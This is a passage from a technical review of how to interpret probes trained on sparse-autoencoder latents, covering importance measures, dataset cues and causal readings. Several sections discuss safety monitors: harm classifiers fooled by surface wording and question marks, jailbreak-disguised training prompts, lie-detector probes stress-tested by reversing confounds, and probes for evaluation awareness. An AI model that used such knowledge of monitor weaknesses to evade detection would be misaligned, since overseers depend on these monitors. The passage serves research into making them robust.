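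Much of this is explained by how a forest grows its trees. Each split considers a random subset of the features, one at a time. If the subset includes the useless feature but not the three informative features correlated with it, the useless feature looks like an excellent choice. The effect weakened when each split could choose from eight features instead of one or three. When none of the twelve features affected the outcome, the correlated ones had almost no advantage.

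Nicodemus and colleagues argue that whether this counts as bias depends on the purpose. A geneticist looking for the region of a chromosome that affects a disease may find high scores for the neighbours of the responsible variant useful. Similarly, high scores for several latents about weapons could point to a topic that affects refusal, but they would be weak evidence about any one of those latents.

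### Shuffling creates impossible prompts

Hooker and Mentch (2019) identify another cause in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*. Shuffling one of two related columns produces combinations of values that never occur, such as pregnant men in a table of patients. The readout has to extrapolate to these rows, so its errors on them may have little to do with how it classifies real ones. In a table of latents, shuffling might turn on the grenade latent for a cake recipe request while all other weapons latents stay off. A tree would still send this row to some leaf, possibly one fitted to very different prompts.

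In one simulation, the outcome depends only on x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Where there is data, a random forest's predictions correctly don't depend on x₂. There is almost no data where one feature is high and the other is low, so many trees predict there from whichever feature they happened to split on. Shuffling x₂ moves many rows into these nearly empty regions, which changes the predictions, raises the forest's error and makes x₂ appear important.

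In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and features x₁ to x₅ each had a weight of 1. When x₁ and x₂ were strongly correlated, random forests and neural networks ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. A linear model kept the correct order. For a linear readout and squared error, permutation importance is about 2wⱼ²sⱼ², where wⱼ is the feature's weight and sⱼ is its standard deviation, so it ranks features by the size of their standardised coefficients.

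Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran this test with a different standard for the correct scores. Hooker and Mentch expect x₁, x₂ and x₃ to score equally because their weights are equal. Borgonovo and colleagues count only the information that a feature adds to the others, so the correct score for x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Ordinary permutation kept the linear model's score near 0.167, which is correct by Hooker and Mentch's standard but, at a correlation of 0.9, about five times too high by the other. Researchers therefore have to choose a standard before calling a score biased.

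In 2021, Hooker and Mentch published a later version of their argument, with Zhou as a coauthor. Its title includes the practical conclusion that "variable importance requires at least one more model".

### Drop-and-retrain

One way to use an additional model is to remove a column and fit the readout again:

importance of feature j = error of the readout refitted without j − error of the full readout.

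Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. It shows how much worse the predictions would be if the researcher had never had the feature. Both readouts receive only real combinations of features, so they don't have to extrapolate as they would with shuffled data. For the rule "A and B", removing either latent limits fidelity to 75%, so the two get equal scores here as well.

The answer concerns the data and the learning algorithm more than the original readout. The refitted readout can use other latents to make up for the missing one, so a latent with a large weight may have a score near zero. In a linear model with squared error, Verdinelli and Wasserman show that the score is

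wⱼ² × (the part of feature j's variance that the other features cannot predict).

If a latent has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with one other latent, the unpredictable part of its variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the score is less than a fifth of what it would be without the overlap. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest dividing by the unpredictable part, which recovers wⱼ² in a linear model. This would mean dividing zero by zero for an exact copy, and one tiny, noisy number by another for a near-copy.

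Retraining takes one extra fit per feature, which is quick for 75 latents and a linear readout but slow for thousands of latents and a large forest. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) finds that the error in these importance scores depends mainly on how far the fitted models fall short of the best possible ones. Scores from a readout that is often wrong are therefore doubtful, even if they aren't used to draw conclusions about the network.

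### Shapley values

Another approach is to divide a single prediction among the features. Lloyd Shapley introduced the underlying formula in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Let v(S) be the readout's expected output when only the features in the set S are known, and let M be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)].

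The second bracket is the change in the expected output when feature j becomes known. The first bracket weights this change so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the features could become known.

Under the rule "A and B", the expected output is 0.25 when nothing is known about a prompt, which is the overall share of refusals. It rises to 0.50 when one latent is known to be active and to 1 when both are. For a prompt where both are active, each latent adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, an average of 0.375. The two averages add up to 0.75, the amount by which this prediction exceeds the overall share. To rank features over a whole dataset, researchers usually average the absolute values. Both latents then score 0.25, so they rank equally.

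When this method is used to explain a model's predictions, it is usually called SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. In the earlier paper *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) liken the standard scores for trees to a Shapley calculation that considers only the order of the splits along the tree's path. Averaging over all orders removes the dependence on branch order. Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first of their two risk trees to 34 people and asked them to divide a 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives.

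Calculating Shapley values directly requires every subset of the features, and 75 latents have about 4 × 10²² subsets. Tree SHAP uses the tree's structure to calculate the exact values quickly. At each split, it follows the matching branch if the feature is known; otherwise it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training prompts that took each one. It tracks all subsets at once as it moves down the tree, so the work grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth instead of doubling with every feature. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

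SHAP scores depend on how the values of "unknown" features are filled in. Interventional SHAP takes them from other rows regardless of the known values, so a latent that the readout ignores always scores zero. Observational SHAP uses values that are plausible given the known ones, so an ignored latent can get a nonzero score because it is correlated with a useful one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general. The interventional version suits questions about the readout, while the observational version suits questions about the data.

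Like shuffling, the interventional version of SHAP creates impossible rows. Borgonovo and colleagues applied SHAP to a linear regression with interaction terms that predicted house prices. The average price in the dataset was about 22.5. For one house with a price of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the SHAP value for property tax was 448. The calculation used artificial combinations of features, and the regression predicted prices around −1,000 for some of them. The problem was minor for a random forest and a neural network fitted to the same data.

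Verdinelli and Wasserman see little reason to prefer Shapley values to drop-and-retrain. They question why a feature's contribution to poor models should count, since most of the subsets in the Shapley average would make poor models. A drop-and-retrain score is easy to interpret as the increase in error when the feature is missing, but it's hard to say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means.

### What happens when a latent has a duplicate

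Suppose latent A is the only one that predicts refusal, and the researcher adds an exact copy of it to the table. The table below shows how each latent's score compares with A's score before the copy was there:

| Method | One copy | Other copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in a ridge regression | about half | about half |
| Permutation, ridge regression, squared error | about a quarter | about a quarter |
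| Impurity, permutation or tree SHAP, single tree | all | none |
| Impurity, random forest | about half | about half |
| Drop-and-retrain | none | none |
| Shapley values with a refit for every subset | half | half |

When two features are identical, a single tree splits on one copy, and the other then can't separate the data any further. Tree SHAP explains the fitted tree, so it gives the unused copy no importance. Ridge regression divides the weight evenly between the copies. Permutation importance depends on the square of the weight, so halving a feature's weight cuts its score to a quarter. If a researcher drops one copy and retrains, the other fully replaces it.

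Each of these results is correct for the quantity it measures, but it is misleading to read a zero as proof that a latent is irrelevant. Credit can be misleading too. If the label depends only on the second copy, Shapley values with refitting still assign half the credit to the first, and more data of this kind could not show which copy matters.

A latent that nearly duplicates another can also get a much lower importance score. In the example of 100 prompts, latent C was active on only one fewer refused prompt than A, and a first split on C would lower the impurity by 0.17, compared with 0.18 for A. But once the tree has split on A, a split on C may not lower the impurity any further, which would leave C with a score of zero.

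SAE latents are prone to being correlated with one another for several reasons. An SAE often has many times more latents than the activation vector has entries, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Some latents are also specialised versions of others, and pooling makes two latents look active together even if they fired at different tokens. Choosing columns by how much they differ between refused and answered prompts adds further correlation. If two latents are each active on 80% of refused prompts and 20% of answered ones, and are otherwise unrelated, they have a correlation of 0.36 in a table with equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, because both track the label.

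Overlap can also hide a whole group of useful features. According to *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, permutation importance can be low when different combinations of features support the same prediction, as Efron found in a study of gene activity in prostate cancer. J-Miner's results suggest this could happen with internal features, because three different sets of variables predicted the models' decisions about equally well.

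### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation is meant to avoid impossible rows without refitting the readout. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) observe that ordinary shuffling breaks a feature's link to the label and its link to the other features, so a high score can result from either. They therefore shuffle a feature only among rows that have similar values of the features related to it. For a grenade latent, this would mean exchanging values only between prompts with similar strengths of the weapons latent.

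Their procedure handles one tree at a time:

1. Measure the tree's accuracy on rows that were not used to grow it.
2. Choose the features to hold roughly constant. In their simulations, these were the ones with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the feature of interest.
3. Collect the thresholds at which the tree splits those features, and use them to divide the rows into groups.
4. Shuffle the feature of interest within each group and measure the accuracy again.
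5. Average the loss of accuracy over all trees.

In simulations with the same twelve coefficients that Nicodemus and colleagues later used, the new scores matched the coefficients better, but correlated features with small or zero coefficients still scored too high. On a dataset of 310 short protein sequences with 104 features, one feature rose from eleventh to seventh place, overtaking two others whose scores had come partly from their correlation with influential features. When Nicodemus and colleagues tested the method, it tended to favour strong independent features instead. It was also so slow that they used only 500 of their 2,000 rows.

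Holding ten binarised latents constant creates up to 1,024 groups, so in a table of 1,000 prompts many groups would have one prompt or none, leaving nothing to shuffle. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid groups. They convert each feature's values to a bell-shaped scale according to rank, predict the feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the results back. In their tests, this brought the scores for the linear model and the neural network close to the correct values. The method works best if the converted features follow a joint normal distribution, which SAE latents probably don't, because they are exactly zero on most prompts and therefore tie for the same rank.

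*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) considers both conditional permutation and drop-and-retrain suitable for testing whether a feature adds information beyond the others, and leaves open which is better in practice. Conditional permutation requires a model of the feature given the other features, while drop-and-retrain requires a model that predicts the label without the feature.

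### Scoring groups of latents

Neither remedy works for duplicates. If two latents are identical, every prompt in a group has the same value of both, so shuffling within groups changes nothing and both score zero. The solution is to remove or shuffle related latents together. Hooker and Mentch recommend doing this for pairs of features and then refitting, because the importance of a pair cannot be calculated from the scores of its members.

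Dropping two correlated latents together can raise the error much more than the sum of the increases from dropping each alone. Suppose a linear readout gives a weight of 1 to each of two latents that have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and no other latent is related to them. Dropping either one and refitting raises the squared error by 0.19. Dropping both raises it by the variance of their sum, 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, which is ten times the total of the separate scores.

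A researcher could group latents by topic, or by clustering those that tend to be active on the same prompts. Clustering doesn't rely on the latents' labels, some of which are wrong. The result is a claim such as "the weapons latents matter for predicting refusal", which is less specific than a claim about one latent but much easier to defend.

### Repeating the fit

Every importance score also depends on which prompts are in the table. The usual check is to draw many random subsets of the prompts, repeat the whole procedure on each, including the choice of columns, and record each latent's rank. A latent that ranks in the top five in 24 of 25 runs is a much safer finding than one that does so in nine. In Habibi and colleagues' readout, for example, the top five latents changed considerably from one sample of prompts to another.

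Burk and colleagues cite two recommendations from other researchers for estimating the uncertainty: 10 to 15 runs, or 25 runs that each train on 90% of the data. The runs are not independent, because any two training sets share most of their prompts. To account for this, Nadeau and Bengio's correction for 25 runs multiplies the variance between runs by 1/25 + 1/9 instead of 1/25, which nearly doubles the standard error.

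With many latents, some will pass any test by chance. If none of 75 latents mattered and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, about four would still appear significant. Burk and colleagues recommend standard corrections for multiple tests. Another useful check is to shuffle the refusal labels and repeat the analysis, which shows how high the scores get by chance.

Repeating an importance estimate shows how noisy it is but does not remove bias, so a stable ranking can still credit the wrong feature in a correlated group. Nicodemus and colleagues averaged over 500 simulated datasets, and the correlated feature with a coefficient of zero still scored higher than independent features whose coefficients were also zero.

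### Tree SHAP on a model's internal disagreements

Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, use tree SHAP to find which internal signals best predict a language model's errors when it judges whether a statement is true. At every layer but the last, they apply the model's final step to the activation vectors at the last few tokens of the prompt, which shows how strongly each vector favours "True" or "False". They treat these readings as arguments for and against the statement, and use a fixed formula in which connected readings strengthen or weaken one another.

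The readout uses 15 features, five for each group of layers (lower, middle and upper). The five are the mean and variance of the readings before and after the formula is applied, and the number of conflicts between connected readings. The readout consists of 100 trees of depth two, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The readout predicted the model's wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.82 on six datasets, the same as a neural network trained on the activations of the last layer.

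The variance of the initial readings had the highest average absolute SHAP value, especially in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues conclude that disagreement in the middle layers is the strongest predictor of wrong answers. The ranking shows that this detector's output depends heavily on that variance, but it is weaker evidence that the variance is more informative than the other features, because the features overlap. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so it is tied to the mean of the same readings. On one set of trivia questions, the variance alone, the mean alone and the full detector each had an AUC of 0.91. Either feature could probably replace the other there, and the SHAP values partly reflect which one the trees happened to use.

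The features for the lower layers ranked low, so Chen and colleagues removed layers and measured performance again. Without the first 12 layers, AUC rose by 2.6 points on one dataset and fell by 2.1 on another. Those layers were therefore useful on at least one dataset, despite their low rank in the combined results.

The signal also depends on how the researchers read the activations. When they replaced their lens with one trained to match the model's final output, agreement between the combined readings and the model's answers rose from 87% to 93% on three datasets, but the detector's average AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.67. So the disagreement that predicts errors is partly a product of the first lens, and a high SHAP value is not enough to tell whether the model uses a similar signal when it answers.

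## Cues that belong to the dataset

A feature can rank high in every refit only because of how the dataset was built. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this when training readouts to recognise harmful requests. Their harmful examples came from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday prompts. One of the SAE latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, since all the harmful examples were instructions.

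They distinguish this kind of cue, a spurious correlation, from noise. Noise is a pattern in the training rows that disappears on new rows from the same collection, so a held-out test exposes it. A spurious correlation holds throughout the collection and fails only outside it. Held-out prompts from HarmBench and Alpaca would contain the same cue, as would every random subset used to check whether a ranking is stable.

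### Why names help

A person who reads a list of the features that best predict harm will probably notice "question marks" at the top, because it looks out of place. The entries of raw activations have no such labels, and a linear readout may spread its reliance on a cue over hundreds of them. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have caught the error with linear readouts alone without reading through the prompts. They add that the latents don't have to come from the model under study. The cue is a property of the prompts, so a researcher can screen a dataset with any model that has an SAE.

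Raw activations can also expose a cue, but with more work. Kantamneni and colleagues followed up on their full-stop latent by checking how the texts ended, and found that ChatGPT's more often ended in a full stop and people's in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression, fitted to raw activations on the same task, over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, which points to the same cue. But this method describes the readout as a whole, while latents can separate several cues so that researchers can examine each one.

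### A formatting cue

Bricken and colleagues found a cue of this kind in their readouts of harmful biology prompts. One latent that fired on instructions about academic formatting had a large negative weight, so it counted towards "harmless". Formatting has no obvious bearing on whether a prompt is dangerous, but the readout had learned a real pattern in the synthetic prompts. In three of the synthetic datasets, the latent was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, and a strong majority of those were harmless.

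The researchers then set the latent to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most test sets, but the change made no real difference on two of the synthetic sets and the set labelled "human".

Relying on the cue also helps on test prompts written in the same way as the training prompts, so the fall mostly shows how many of the test sets shared the cue. It doesn't prove that the latent was useful. The result on the human set is more informative, because the readout did just as well on that set without the latent. The researchers also showed that the cue could mislead both the classifier built on latents and the one built on raw activations. Cues they found through the most heavily weighted raw activations had much less effect on either classifier.

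### Translated and encoded prompts

In the same study, the classifier built on latents did better on translated and encoded prompts, with an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the one built on raw activations (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The gap was wider than on the original versions of the same prompts. In one example, the raw-activation classifier changed its answer when a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia was written in text-message shorthand, but the latent classifier did not.

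Translating a prompt changes its language but keeps most of its content. The formatting latent still fired mainly on harmless prompts in the translated set, as it did in two other sets, so this cue may account for some of the 0.96.

Other datasets gave the opposite result. Kantamneni and colleagues tested readouts on eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language or in how names were written, and logistic regression on raw activations generally did better than readouts that used latents. To check whether irrelevant latents were to blame, they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance on each of three datasets. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the changed prompts by 0.02 on one dataset and 0.05 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the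 change of prompts, so most of the loss probably came from relevant latents that didn't fire on the new inputs, like the living-room latent that missed the French phrase.

### Hallucination detectors on new data

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests readouts that predict whether a model's answer is a hallucination. Most of the data comes from RAGTruth, a set of answers that human annotators had checked against the material in the prompt. RAGTruth covers answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data.

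The researchers fitted logistic regressions and random forests to raw activations at the last token, with a separate readout for each layer. They also trained a classifier on SAE latents, using either all of them or the 4,096 that differed most between hallucinated and correct answers. The table gives AUCs for Llama-2-7B. The last row shows what happened when they applied readouts trained on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages:

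| Test data | Hallucinated answers | Logistic regression | Random forest | SAE classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions | 52% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 46% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| RAGTruth, business descriptions | 86% | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RAGTruth, all three | | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD | | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Logistic regression did better on the three tasks combined than on any one of them. This is possible because the tasks' hallucination rates differ so much that a readout can rank most hallucinations above most correct answers just by recognising the business descriptions. These are easy to recognise because their prompts contain data in a distinctive format, and a linear readout of the last layer identified them perfectly.

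A rule that labels every business description a hallucination and every other answer correct had an AUC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a published detector that uses the model's attention and other internal signals, scored between 0.73 and 0.75. On the business descriptions alone, one version of it scored 0.40, worse than guessing.

All three kinds of readout were at chance when tested on SQuAD. The activations did contain usable information, because readouts trained on SQuAD itself reached AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth also failed, with AUCs of 0.45 to 0.50 over the three tasks. Even within RAGTruth, a logistic regression trained on one task and tested on another scored only 0.45 to 0.56.

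Two details make the failure somewhat less clear-cut. The datasets were labeled by different procedures, with a language model judging the SQuAD answers against reference answers. The researchers also appear to have calculated the AUCs from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. For example, the SAE classifier has an AUC of exactly 0.50 wherever it flags every answer. A badly placed threshold could produce that result even if the underlying scores ranked the answers correctly. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that general hallucination detectors are unlikely to transfer, and recommend narrower targets, such as whether the model has information about the person or thing in question.

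### Baselines that see only the surface

The rule about business descriptions is a surface-cue baseline, a classifier with no access to the model's internals. Kazei's question-only classifiers served the same purpose. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) built another such baseline in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. A separate language model with 22.7 million parameters turned each question into a vector, and a classifier used the vector to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

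A question contains several hints about whether a model will answer it correctly. A model may be good at science and poor at history, so the subject alone can predict errors. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck. Some datasets also list only one of several correct answers, which makes certain kinds of question look harder than they are.

On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the question-only baseline scored 0.83 and a readout of the model's activations scored 0.89. Seo and colleagues then divided the data so that no subject appeared in both the training and test sets. The baseline fell to 0.58 and the readout to 0.70. The readout's original score was mostly due to subject matter, yet its lead over the baseline doubled, from 0.06 to 0.13 before rounding. On a set of questions that called for longer answers, though, the lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07. The readout's lead may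 also overstate how much the activations reveal about what the model knows, because such a small baseline could miss hints in the question that a larger one would find.

Word counts can be enough to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained SVMs to make this distinction from the last-layer activations of several models. The SVMs were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

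A strong baseline shows that a surface cue would suffice, but the readout might still be using something else. Changing the cue tests whether it is.

### Test sets that break the correlation

In their first test, Wang and colleagues trained SVMs on Alpaca and one of two collections of harmful prompts, then tried them on two other datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful prompts. Across seven models, the SVMs caught between 0% and 43% of these prompts. One likely reason is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, so harmful instructions looked like the harmless ones in Alpaca. This cue would be the reverse of the one the Google DeepMind team found.

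In another test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept their sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. For Llama-3.1-8B, the SVM trained on AdvBench and Alpaca correctly classified only 21% of the new prompts as harmless. Accuracy rose to 96% when GPT-4o also rephrased them, so the SVM had evidently been relying on phrasing. Single words mattered too. The SVMs flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

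Better training data seems to prevent much of this, although Wang and colleagues regard it as inherent to probing. After finding the question-mark cue, Smith and colleagues made the formatting of the two collections more alike. They added harmful prompts disguised by jailbreaks, and harmless tasks that quote harmful text, such as counting the words in it. A linear readout of Gemma 2 9B then had an AUC of 0.999 on data from other sources, including AdvBench, with jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Readouts of around 20 latents did nearly as well on data like that used in training, but distinctly worse on the new set.

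A test can go further and reverse the correlation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this for linear readouts meant to detect a model's false statements. They suspected that some of these readouts were tracking whether the model had followed its instructions, because honest answers usually follow instructions too. In their test, they ask the model for a sum and tell it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

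On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier readouts had an AUC below 0.40, and most were below 0.20. An AUC near zero is more revealing than one near 0.5 because it means the readout consistently ranks the answers by the wrong property. The remaining readout had an AUC of 0.96 but scored 0.00 on another test, in which the model plays a character who privately believes something false.

The researchers then trained a linear readout on simple facts and on questions whose prompts require the wrong answer. It scored 1.00 on all three tests, as expected, because they chose the training data to break those correlations. More persuasively, it scored 0.98 at separating true answers from false ones when both followed a prompt to role-play someone such as a flat-earther. Passing such tests rules out only the cues that someone thought to test. On Gemma 4 31B, for example, one earlier readout was nearly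 perfect on all three tests but scored 0.17 on the role-play data.

Prompt layout is another common dataset cue. Some readouts meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested may instead respond to the standard layout of benchmark questions, according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that training on paired prompts that separate layout from context does recover a genuine signal. For readouts of how well language learners write, *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) attributes poor results on other collections to the language and topic of the texts.

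### Random latents and retraining

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares a readout of 20 selected latents with a readout of 20 active latents drawn at random, a control that is easy to add to any table of latents. If the random set does nearly as well, information about the label is spread widely across the activations, as can happen when the two classes come from different sources, and the names of the selected latents explain little. However, a readout that beats the random set may still rely on a cue. For example, a latent for question marks would have easily beaten random latents on HarmBench and Alpaca.

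To test a suspect latent, a researcher can remove it, retrain the classifier, and compare scores on familiar data and on data from another source. If the score falls only on the familiar data, that suggests the latent carries a cue that belongs to the dataset. Related latents may carry the same cue, so it is safer to remove them as a group. Even then the cue remains in the activations. Bricken and colleagues found that the part of the activation vector their SAE failed to reconstruct predicted harm about as well as the latents did.

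Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, considers this kind of removal a fairer test of latents than whether a readout that uses few of them generalises better, because a person can remove the latents for a known cue without collecting data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. He and his colleagues had demonstrated this on a classifier that relied on gender. Deleting the gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, and he accepts that the task was therefore easier than they had thought.

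## Why a predictive feature may not be one the model uses

Suppose a readout of refusal works on prompts from new sources, the same latents rank highest in every refit, and the researcher has ruled out the obvious dataset cues. The top latent may still play no part in how the model refuses, because a latent only has to vary with refusal to help predict it.

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) uses the standard definition of a cause, under which a feature causes a behaviour if setting the feature to a different value from outside can change the behaviour. Fitting a readout involves no such change, since researchers use values that the network produced by itself.

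### Four ways to predict refusal without causing it

In the diagrams below, an arrow means that one thing influences another. X is a latent with a large weight in the readout, and Y is some other latent.

| Situation | Diagram |
|---|---|
| Shared cause | X ← topic → refusal |
| Record of a decision | X ← decision → refusal |
| Noise cancelling | X ← noise → Y ← signal → refusal |
| Redundant copies | X ← signal → Y → refusal |

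None of them has a path of arrows leading from X to refusal, so changing X would not change the model's behaviour.

Requests about explosives often mention chemicals, so the topic could activate a latent for chemical names while also causing refusal through other latents. The chemical latent would then predict refusal, but switching it off would not stop the model from refusing.

A latent can also reflect an outcome that earlier layers have already determined. Suppose the layers up to layer 12 determine that the model will refuse, and a latent at layer 20 becomes active because the reply will be apologetic. This latent may predict refusal better than any of the earlier latents that led to the refusal, because it reflects their combined result. The best predictor in the table can therefore be a latent that has no effect on whether the model refuses.

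Two latents may carry the same signal even though later layers use only one of them. Because both predict equally well, the readout may put all its weight on the unused one. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) make this point about brain scans in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, where a fitted classifier may select one of two equally informative locations and ignore the other.

Noise cancelling is the least intuitive of the four, because X by itself contains no information about refusal. It needs a worked example.

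Gaps between prediction and influence occur in real models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, which processes both images and text, a linear readout of the full activation vector performs at ceiling at every layer, but the causal effect is concentrated at one layer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), readouts can recover which broader category a concept belongs to in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions found this way often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

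### A large weight on a feature without signal

Brain-imaging researchers ran into this problem earlier. They trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and often took the largest weights to mark the places involved in a mental process. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed with small examples why this can fail. In the first, there are two features:

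x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal of interest and d is a distractor unrelated to it. The distractor might be the patient's heartbeat in a brain recording, or the prompt's formality in a table of latents. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ leaves exactly s, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two features get weights of equal size, although x₂ contains no signal.

Common importance scores would not reveal this, because the readout does depend on x₂ and would get worse if a researcher shuffled that column or removed it and retrained the readout.

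In the second example, the feature without signal gets the larger weight. The two classes have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so x₂ has the same average in both and does not help to tell them apart by itself. Within each class, the features vary around these averages with the following variances (on the diagonal) and covariances:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| x₂ | −0.30 | 0.15 |

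If both classes follow normal distributions with this covariance matrix, Σ, the best possible classifier is linear discriminant analysis. Its weights are the inverse of Σ times the difference between the class averages, which is (3, 0):

w = Σ⁻¹(3, 0) = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

This is proportional to (1, 2). The reason is the negative covariance. When noise pushes x₁ up, it tends to push x₂ down, so adding 2x₂ offsets much of the noise in x₁. The variance within each class falls from 1.02 for x₁ alone to

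1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42

for x₁ + 2x₂, while the gap between the classes stays at 3. With equally common classes, accuracy rises from about 93% to 99%.

A classifier can also cancel noise using measurements taken at different times. Haufe and colleagues describe one that uses brain activity from before and after a stimulus. The difference between the two measurements may be very informative, so the earlier one can get a large weight even though it cannot contain information about a stimulus that hasn't happened yet. A table with latents from both an early token and the last one could produce the same effect.

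The largest weight in Habibi and colleagues' readout had the opposite sign to its latent's correlation with refusal. A milder form of noise cancelling might explain this, though the missing intercept makes it hard to be sure.

### From filter to pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector w a filter because it extracts the signal from a mixture. They contrast it with the pattern vector a, which shows how strongly the extracted signal is present in each feature. Their main result is a formula for calculating the pattern of any linear readout from its filter.

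To derive it, first subtract the average from every column of the table, so that the readout's score is w·x with an average of zero. Then split the features into a part that varies with the score and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

x = a × score + remainder

Multiply both sides by the score and average over all prompts. The remainder drops out because it is uncorrelated with the score, which leaves

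average of (x × score) = a × variance of the score.

Since the score is w·x, the left side equals Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features over all prompts, with both classes together. Therefore

a = Σₓw / variance of the score.

The pattern is proportional to the features' covariance matrix times the filter. Each entry is the covariance between one feature and the readout's score, divided by the variance of the score.

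In the second example, the distance between the class averages adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁, which becomes 3.27 over both classes. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the filter (1, 2) gives

x₁: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

x₂: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ contains the signal. The pattern is also proportional to (1, 0) in the first example, because the score there is s and x₂ is uncorrelated with s.

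If a researcher fits a readout's weights by ordinary least squares, the correction gives a pattern proportional to each feature's covariance with the label. For a yes-or-no label, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the feature's averages in the two classes, which is the score Kantamneni and colleagues used to choose features before fitting anything. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that such a readout improves prediction but adds nothing to the interpretation. With a penalty or a different loss function, the pattern is only approximately proportional to the covariance.

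They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 features each, mixing a weak signal with a strong distractor and random noise. The signal and the distractor overlapped in some features. The table shows how closely each set of numbers matched the true pattern of the signal, measured by correlation:

| Method | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.44 |
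| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Each feature's correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Patterns calculated from the weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the readouts consistently gave large weights across datasets to a group of features that contained only the distractor. Refitting a readout many times would therefore not expose the mistake.

A small readout trained with an L1 penalty uses a short list of features, but some of them can be there only to cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues also point out that a filter with few nonzero weights may extract a signal that is present in many features. If the signal is likely to be confined to a few features, they suggest putting the penalty on the pattern instead of the filter.

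### What the pattern leaves open

The correction solves only the problem of noise cancelling. Latents that share a cause with refusal, record the decision, or hold an unused copy all contain the signal, so they can still have large entries in the pattern.

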